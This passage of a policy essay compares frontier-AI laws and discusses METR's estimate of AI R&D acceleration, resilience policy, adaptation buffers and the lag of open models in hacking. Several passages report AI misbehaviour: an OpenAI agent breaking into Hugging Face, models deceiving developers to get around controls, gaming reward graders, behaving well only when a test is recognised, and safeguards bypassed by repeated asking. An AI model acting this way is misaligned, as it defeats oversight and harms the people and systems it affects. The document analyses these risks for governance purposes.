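| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | All general-purpose models; extra duties for the most capable, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
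| What they disclose | To the public: a safety framework and a report on each new model. To the state: risks from internal use | To the public: a safety framework | Mainly to regulators: technical documents, test results and risk assessments. To the public: a summary of training data |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
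| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The Illinois law, SB 315, resembles the other two state laws and also takes effect in January 2027. Its main addition is that it requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require such audits. California only requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, so a company could comply by reporting that it hardly used any.

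The American penalties are small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for most of SB 53, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, or 3%.

California's narrow definition of a reportable incident is a more serious weakness. Developers generally have to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, only if the theft leads to death or injury. The same condition applies when a developer loses control of a model. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader definition, which includes damage to property.

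This definition will exclude many near misses, which are often the most informative events. Hartford's boiler inspectors learned much from cracks in boilers that had not yet burst. Two months after OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, the evaluation group METR sent the US Senate written testimony about it (listed on METR's *Updates* page). A similar break-in with no injuries might well fall outside SB 53's definition, although officials would learn more about the risk from it than from a year without reports.

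### What companies have reported so far

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), so companies have been subject to it for eleven months. There is still no official public count of the incidents they have reported. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must produce anonymised annual summaries, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or public safety. Only a handful of companies are large enough to face most of the law's duties, so even an anonymised account could reveal who was involved. The first summary may therefore contain little detail.

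Outsiders can check companies' public documents more easily. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its published framework seemed to require. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, which would otherwise be only a broken promise.

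Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models show why outside review matters. METR, a non-profit based in Berkeley, examined the section on AI that automates AI research in the February 2026 report. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. METR added in an updated review that the report also depended substantially on evidence that was not public. Someone reading only the report would have had difficulty judging whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion.

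### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, new capabilities may arrive before society has adapted to the last ones, so officials have good reason to want to know how fast this is happening. AI companies hold the most relevant data, and METR got much closer to this evidence later in the year.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the analysis.

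METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the published estimates use Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
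| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would have been progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

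Readers can check only part of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration, which readers would need to forecast the next year.

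Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern, since a public guide to accelerating AI research could be dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR did at least negotiate the right to say how much its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

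Redactions on this scale can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Companies may be more willing to share evidence about whether their AI agents misbehave than about how quickly the companies are improving their models.

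METR's access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said its research had accelerated, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded much more reassuring than the evidence behind it.

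The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

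An outside assessment can provide evidence on points that a company's own report leaves unclear, but this one needed a willing company and a well-funded evaluator. METR's index of updates mentions about $71 million in commitments raised in six months, which helps explain how METR can work without payment from the companies it studies. Illinois will need auditors for every large developer each year, and if the developers choose and pay them, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest as the steamboat inspectors of 1838.

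Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A more routine solution would be to give unredacted documents to a public body that can keep them secure, as Casper and colleagues recommend. SB 53 comes close to this by requiring companies to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but it does not require them to submit those versions to the state.

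### Evidence in comments to US regulators

Companies can also volunteer evidence when the government asks for comments on possible rules. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal consultations on AI. After removing very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, they used an AI model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

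In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society organisations and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mainly on websites. This is evidence against the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical references, at least in public comments. But companies can also influence policy through lobbying, testimony and the media.

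About half of all commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once. Businesses were no more likely to do this than other groups, and 38 organisations of various kinds accounted for 55% of these self-citations. But 64% of businesses' self-citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% of universities'. Preprints can be sound, and peer review is often too slow for AI research, but regulators have to judge a preprint's quality without much help.

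Tran and colleagues argue that the low number of citations conflicts with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. This goes slightly beyond their data, because they compared groups. The businesses that ask for evidence may not be the ones that cite little, and trade associations may supply sources on their members' behalf. Citations are also a poor measure of what a company knows. An AI developer's most valuable evidence is usually its internal data, which it cannot cite without publishing. The strongest reason to require disclosure by law is that companies are unlikely to share this data just because they are invited to comment.

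### Deciding in advance what evidence should trigger

The American laws require companies to reveal risks, but they mostly do not specify what should happen when a company finds one. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model reaches them. But each company chooses its own thresholds and responses, and can weaken them if it publishes a justification within 30 days. California's Department of Technology must review the law every year from 2027, but only to advise on which models and developers it should cover.

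The EU goes somewhat further. Under its code of practice, developers should decide beforehand what level of risk is acceptable and not proceed with a model that exceeds it. The European Commission can also restrict or recall a model. But companies still draft their own criteria, and the AI Act does not specify which test result should lead to a recall.

The *Science* paper suggests filling this gap with if-then protocols, which set out in advance how to respond to particular findings. Governments already use them in fiscal policy and disaster planning. People who disagree about whether a danger will materialise may still agree on what to do if it does. A sceptic who considers the danger remote gives up little by agreeing to a strict response. Agreeing beforehand also makes it harder for a regulator to overreact to a bad result.

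METR's figures show how difficult it would be to write such a rule. Suppose a law required some action once AI research at a company was progressing at twice its earlier pace. METR's main estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes values both below and above 2, whether the rule applied would depend more on who bore the burden of proof than on the number itself. The rule would not yet apply if the regulator had to show that the pace exceeded 2, but it would already apply if the company had to show that its pace was below 2.

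Companies have sometimes accepted the burden of proof voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. Legislators could reasonably put the burden on the company when the required action is cheap, such as admitting an independent auditor with full access, and on the regulator when it is expensive, such as halting a release. A weak warning would then be enough to require an action like an audit, which would produce the better evidence the government would need before imposing anything expensive.

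Triggers also give companies an incentive to run fewer tests or choose easier ones, because they face restrictions if their own tests show a dangerous capability. Outsiders should therefore make the most important measurements. The same protocol could specify which findings would loosen a rule. Frontier developers have less reason to look for evidence of safety than gene-splicing researchers had, because none of the state laws offers them lighter duties in return.

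## The proposal to make resilience the centre of AI policy

Reporting laws and audits can warn a government that AI is gaining a dangerous capability, but somebody still has to prepare for its misuse. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this preparation should be the main strategy against catastrophic risks. They see the history of computer security as a precedent for AI.

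"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that earlier general-purpose technologies are a good guide to how it will spread. A normal technology can still be important, and the paper counts electricity as one. Many AI safety researchers worry instead that AI will become far more capable than people and pursue its own goals. The two views lead to nearly opposite advice about who should have powerful AI.

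### Why they expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as a new language model, from the products companies build with them and from how people use those products. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in models need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI in its most consequential uses. The two authors examined about 50 kinds of software that predict individuals' behaviour, for example to judge the risk of crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex hospital tool shows why caution makes sense. Epic, a maker of medical records software, sold a system for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so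 some of its apparent success in testing came from cases doctors had already identified.

Elsewhere, the speed of adoption depends on how quickly people change their habits and organisations adapt. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption has risen since, though the Banque de France's survey of firms suggests that benefits still lag well behind use.

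### Why they want defences downstream

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on model safeguards because a capability's harmfulness depends on context, which the model often lacks. For example, an attacker may search social media for an employee's personal details, write a persuasive email to steal their password, and then use it. Writing the email is not malicious in itself, and the plan that connects the steps exists only in the attacker's own software, so the model cannot tell whether the person asking for the email is a marketer or a fraudster. Refusing such requests to avoid helping some criminals would also fail honest customers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put more trust in email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training. They also oppose giving models more private information about users to help them judge requests, because an attacker who tricked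 the model could steal that information.

This argument is strong for emails but weaker for requests with few innocent uses, such as instructions for making a pathogen more infectious. A company that runs its own model can also recover some of the missing context by looking for suspicious patterns across a user's requests. It loses that option if it releases an open model, whose weights anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one such model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past most of its safeguards by asking again a few times.

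Tests before release also miss improvements that users make afterwards. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that users can get more from a model by letting it compute for longer, connecting it to tools or giving it data that its developer never had. They cite a small open model that matched a larger reasoning model from OpenAI once it was set up to combine many of its own attempts at an answer. Most of them work for Google DeepMind, which would have to follow any rules on models, but they want resilience to complement such rules, not replace them.

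Narayanan and Kapoor are more hostile to nonproliferation, whether through licences for developers, chip export controls or a ban on open models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already public, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore a licensing law. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or a similar material, which inspectors can watch for, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. A government would have to monitor more and more people to keep a capability scarce.

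Restriction also creates single points of failure. If most applications depend on a few models, a flaw in one exposes every application built on it, much as the dominance of Windows helped worms spread. And if the main defence is to keep a model's weights secret, a single leak defeats it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard in the model stops 95% of attacks, while three downstream defences each stop only 70% and fail independently. Together, the three defences let through 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of attacks, compared with 5% for the safeguard, and they keep working if someone steals the model. Adding the safeguard would reduce the share to about 0.14%, so the calculation favours having both. Real defences would do worse, because they tend to fail together in organisations that neglect security.

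Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they regard estimates of AI's catastrophic risk as such beliefs. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it might help criminals. Courts and officials eventually lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But encryption is a favourable example for their argument because it mainly protects its users, whereas a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as much as defenders.

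### Four groups of resilience policy

The 2025 essay sorts proposals for resilience into four groups.

| Aim | Examples |
|---|---|
| Protect the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets |
| Build the capacity to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government, AI literacy, international cooperation |
| Warn and defend | Early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, incentives for defenders to adopt AI |
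| Spread AI and control over it | Competition, open models, wide access for defence, several regulators instead of one |

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of these policies to help no matter what AI turns out to be. The exception is distributing AI and control over it more widely, which they admit might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend doing this, but cautiously and while being ready to change course.

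This readiness is less useful for open models than for the other policies in the group. A government can merge two regulators or change its competition policy, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Collingridge wanted decisions that are easy to correct, and releasing the weights of a dangerous model is very hard to correct.

The disagreement behind this is hard to settle by compromise because containing a superintelligent AI might require governments to concentrate control over the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent that concentration to protect people from companies, criminals and governments that use AI for their own ends. They think this kind of misuse is much more likely than an uncontrolled superintelligence, so they accept some extra risk from superintelligence.

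### The restatement of November 2026

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani, who had worked on California's expert report. The three founded STABL, a non-profit research organisation, at the same time. Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They still think human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society.

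Kapoor and colleagues now give more attention to reforming institutions. Some people say AI will soon cure most diseases, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept the reply but also want to ask how regulators could make drug testing faster and more efficient. They see institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform, and write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central".

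The new position also treats the speed of AI research as more important. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this speed was not directly relevant to AI's effects, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. STABL plans to measure how far AI can automate AI research, partly to get early warning of what may follow. Faster progress makes the resilience proposal more necessary but harder to carry out, since societies will have less time to prepare for each new danger.

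### Adaptation buffers

The time societies have to adapt depends on the cost of training the world's best model, which keeps rising, and the cost of matching an existing model, which keeps falling. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner concludes that governments may be able to limit who builds the largest models, but not who eventually gets a particular capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid.

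Toner compares this with an imaginary world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner therefore proposes treating the delay before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer. Suppose an AI company finds in January that its newest model can help an unskilled attacker break into water companies' control systems. Eight months later, in September, an open model can do the same. The water companies need twelve months to repair their systems, so almost anyone could attack them for four months, until the following January. If the buffer lasts *B* months and the defences take *D* months, society is exposed for *D* − *B* months, or not at all if the defences are ready first.

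| What changes | Buffer (months) | Defences take (months) | Exposed for (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Restrictions delay the spread by four months | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Water companies work faster | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Two months' delay and two months' faster work | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Restrictions also keep the model from defenders | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Four months' delay, but nobody builds defences | 12 | Never ready | No end |

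Temporary restriction and resilience therefore complement each other. A delay helps only if defenders use it, and without it they may not finish their work in time. A restriction can make matters worse if it denies defenders the model they need to find weaknesses in their own systems, which is why schemes such as Project Glasswing give them early access.

Toner supports short delays, such as the current practice of keeping the most advanced models closed for months before open equivalents appear. Better forecasting would also help. If the water companies in the example had learned of the danger four months before the AI company's model could exploit it, they would have been ready by September without any restriction. AI companies already run trials to measure how much their models help people with biological weapons, and these trials can provide this kind of warning.

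Defences arrive gradually. If a twelfth of the water companies finish their repairs each month, a third are still vulnerable in September, and the average company spends about 20 days exposed. A further two months' delay would cut this average to about 5 days, because fewer companies would be vulnerable and they would remain so for less time. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation can gain at most a few months, so investment in resilience is more urgent. That is a good reason not to rely on restriction, but in this example a two-month delay removes three-quarters of the exposure. The example does overstate the benefit of short delays, since the slowest organisations often take years to make repairs, and no realistic delay would protect them.

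### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between the best closed and open models gives a rough estimate of the buffer. AISI measured this lag for hacking by giving models 70 short tasks and a set of simulated computer networks to attack. One network required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The strongest open model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and got as far into the 32-step attack as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months. A full-length attempt on a network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, against $85 with the closed models it matched. The networks had no human defenders and none of the alarms of a well-protected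 company, so a real attack would be harder.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. The release dates of the models that GLM-5.2 matched imply the lags below. The research group Epoch AI publishes its estimates in *Open-weight models*.

| Estimate | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
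| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates of the lag are fairly similar in size, but they differ on whether it is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shortened, while Epoch AI's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's range. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so public tests may make open models look closer to the best closed ones than they are.

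If defences take 12 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months leaves society exposed for 5 to 8 months. Governments would have to make the lag 1.7 to 3 times as long as it is now to close that gap by delay alone. They would also have little time before the capability reached ordinary computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before.

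The lag is only a rough guide to the buffer. A company may know what its model can do months before releasing it, which gives defenders more time if the company tells them. But an attacker who steals a closed model or bypasses its safeguards does not have to wait for an open one. AISI also warns that its results do not show how soon open models will match the large advances of April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

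### Attackers need not wait for slow adoption

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but is much more worried about its dangers. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan report his argument that AI models develop abilities even their developers did not foresee. Thompson thinks this could justify extraordinary regulations to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous.

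They concede that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. But they reply that their argument about misuse rests on the offence-defence balance, which societies can improve, and never depended on slow adoption. Someone planning a biological attack, for instance, still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can act at each of those points, as they do by screening DNA orders.

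Recent evidence shows how quickly attackers might move. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open model releases, as saying that hospitals cannot change their tactics within a week as ransomware gangs can.

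Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agent broke in. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. But Hugging Face employs many software engineers. If hospitals adopt useful AI slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, they will probably adopt AI defences slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption therefore supports part of Thompson's concern. It means that governments cannot leave the spread of defences to the market, though it does not show that restriction would work. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that spreading defences needs investment and planning.

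### AI research may speed up beyond what institutions can handle

A related worry is that AI will help to produce new capabilities faster than institutions can respond to them. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration supports this worry. If a new threat appears every six months and each takes twelve months to defend against, defenders face two at any time. If one appears every three months, they face four, often with the same experts and budget.

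If only the leading companies use AI to speed up their research, open models will fall further behind and each buffer will lengthen. The buffer will shorten if developers of open models use AI to speed up their own research.

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI will soon fully automate research. They see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents wrote. However, AI can speed up research considerably by taking over programming and other well-defined parts, even if it can't write a good paper by itself. METR's estimate concerns progress on well-specified tasks, which include much of what an attacker would want help with.

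Toner admits that adaptation might fail if progress is very fast. If several new kinds of attack, economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil all arrive within a few years, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". The most promising response to fast progress is to build defences that governments can start on before they know which capability or threat will come next, such as clean indoor air and offline backups.

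### Loss of control could leave nothing to learn from

People can learn from a failure only if they survive it and still have the power to change things. Engineers could study a burst boiler, but if an AI system took control from people, those people might never be able to correct the mistake. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano was concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

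Toner explicitly excludes AI takeover from the case for adaptation buffers, because humanity has long experience of people misusing new tools but none of machines more capable than humans. Narayanan and Kapoor address the danger more directly, noting that organisations do not hand important decisions to untested systems. For example, if a robot told to get paperclips quickly stole them, people would switch it off long before putting it in charge of a factory.

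This reply works for an obviously careless AI, but not for one that behaves well because it recognises a test. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it, since developers can inspect a model's internals. If they are wrong, a deceptive system could gain more trust at every stage, and the gradual process they rely on would give it more power.

They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They hope research can settle the question for AI, as further observations did for the asteroid. But companies are building more capable AI while researchers study the danger, whereas watching the asteroid did not bring it any closer.

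Christiano's forecast is a personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such estimates vary enormously and aren't based on a record of similar events. That is a reason to distrust a precise probability, but it doesn't justify assuming a low one. The possibility of irreversible harm also makes waiting for better evidence more valuable, as in the calculation about pausing gene splicing, and so strengthens the case for some limits on the most advanced systems. Toner finds chip export controls more realistic for limiting these systems than for stopping terrorists, because training the best models takes hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

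Resilience still has a role here, but people have to build it before anything goes wrong. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes two kinds of preparation. One is to maintain the physical and institutional conditions that would let people contain an AI system, however capable it became. The other is to make sure society could survive the containment, which might require restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure. If hospitals and power companies cannot operate without AI, officials will hesitate to switch it off, perhaps for too long. Practising how to operate without AI would also help during ordinary failures, such as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage.

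### Governments underinvest in resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan say governments have done so little to build resilience because it needs legislation, money, cooperation between agencies and help for thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities. The US federal government is not good at this kind of work, which many groups can block. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily, and voters may find it fair to burden the companies that create the risk.

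The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that no single company or agency gains enough from resilience to pay for it, because the benefits are spread across society. Governments can reward investment through tax credits, public purchasing or a promise to buy a vaccine before anyone has developed it. They can also use liability and insurance to make AI developers bear more of the cost of harm.

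Kapoor and Narayanan answer that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, and that if they fail they will end up imposing more onerous and less effective restrictions. This is good advice but a weak reply, because unfunded defences protect no one. This weakness suggests that a government should not lift a restriction because of resilience measures it has only promised. It could make lifting the restriction depend on those measures being in place, for example by letting a temporary limit on access expire once hospitals and utilities had passed a test of their defences.

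### What exists so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups resilience measures by what they do. For example, a second login step helps an organisation resist cyberattacks, separating its networks lets it absorb the damage, and offline backups help it recover. Reporting the incident helps others adapt. The report calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are not. There is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against harms from AI.

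Weakness in one place can also undo progress in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because damaged roads and railways kept staff from reaching work. An AI policy that strengthened hospitals' computers but ignored their electricity supply could fail in the same way.

Money for AI resilience is increasing from a low level. These are some of the commitments that the report and the OpenAI Foundation describe.

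| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Societal Resilience Fund, including labelling of AI-generated media and public education |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million, in grants of up to £200,000 | Protecting societal systems |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects |
| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community projects, economic opportunity |
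| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million, in grants not yet final when announced | AI resilience |

Together these come to about $200 million, or roughly 0.6% of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. The total leaves out OpenAI's $1 billion programme for cyber defenders. It also leaves out ordinary public spending, such as on vaccines and flood defences, some of which would help in an AI crisis.

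According to Goemans and colleagues, the British institute's programme also studies how people and firms use AI, to understand risks such as financial instability caused by autonomous agents. This research could provide evidence that tests on models alone cannot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is more urgent in tone, and suggests that government preparation for terrorism using AI may be particularly crucial in the coming months.

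### The OpenAI Foundation's interest

The largest programme in the table belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba names the programme's four initial areas: biological threats, cyberattacks on critical systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The foundation has pledged $25 billion to resilience and medical research combined but has not said how much will go to each. It expects to spend more than $1 billion across several programmes in the first year.

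OpenAI's early team thought making AI beneficial depended mainly on aligning the models. Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, now considers alignment only part of the task. He compares AI with electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and wiring codes. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because many of those wiring codes became law and bound the companies that sold electricity as well as the people who used it.

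The foundation's wealth depends on its large share in OpenAI, which would benefit if governments concluded that society should adapt to AI instead of restricting it. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) warns that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword. It notes that technology companies already use the word to promote their philanthropy and oppose regulation, and that it can shift responsibility onto the people who have to cope with their products.

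The grants can still be useful, since better masks and cleaner air protect people whoever pays for them. The conflict of interest matters more for research on whether OpenAI's models are safe or harm children. Robert Kehoe's laboratory, which the lead industry financed, illustrates the risk when a company's money funds most of the research on its product. The foundation could reduce the problem by letting outsiders choose the recipients and guaranteeing their right to publish, and governments could fund some of the same research themselves.

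### Measuring a society's readiness

A government that wants to invest in resilience needs to know where it is weak. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring three things for each risk:

- **Vulnerability** covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as a country's reliance on digital services or the health of its population.
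- **Coping capacity** covers the resources available immediately after a shock, such as emergency services, medical stockpiles and cybersecurity staff.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term measures, such as training more specialists, protecting infrastructure and screening orders for DNA.

They tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. The exercise suggested that Australia should improve its medical stockpiles, screening of orders for dangerous materials, and government cybersecurity. They did not try to give the country an overall score. They also found it hard to judge whether Australia was well enough prepared, because they had no agreed standard of adequate resilience and no comparable results from other countries. They found a detailed international index for health security but none with usable detail for cybersecurity.

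They also left out loss of control, because researchers have not yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it. A country could therefore do well on the framework and still be unprepared for the danger that worries Christiano most. Simons and colleagues have since adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents and tried it on Microsoft's public documents, which show what a company promises more reliably than what it does.

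Most of the proposed indicators measure resources, which are easier to count than results. A country can have many cybersecurity specialists and still be slow to repair its hospitals' computers. One proposed indicator, the rate at which organisations install patches, is closer to a measure of results. Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI all estimate how many months open models trail closed ones, but there is no comparable estimate of how many months hospitals or water companies need to prepare. Regulators could start to produce one by running unannounced exercises and publishing how long each sector takes to fix the weaknesses these reveal.
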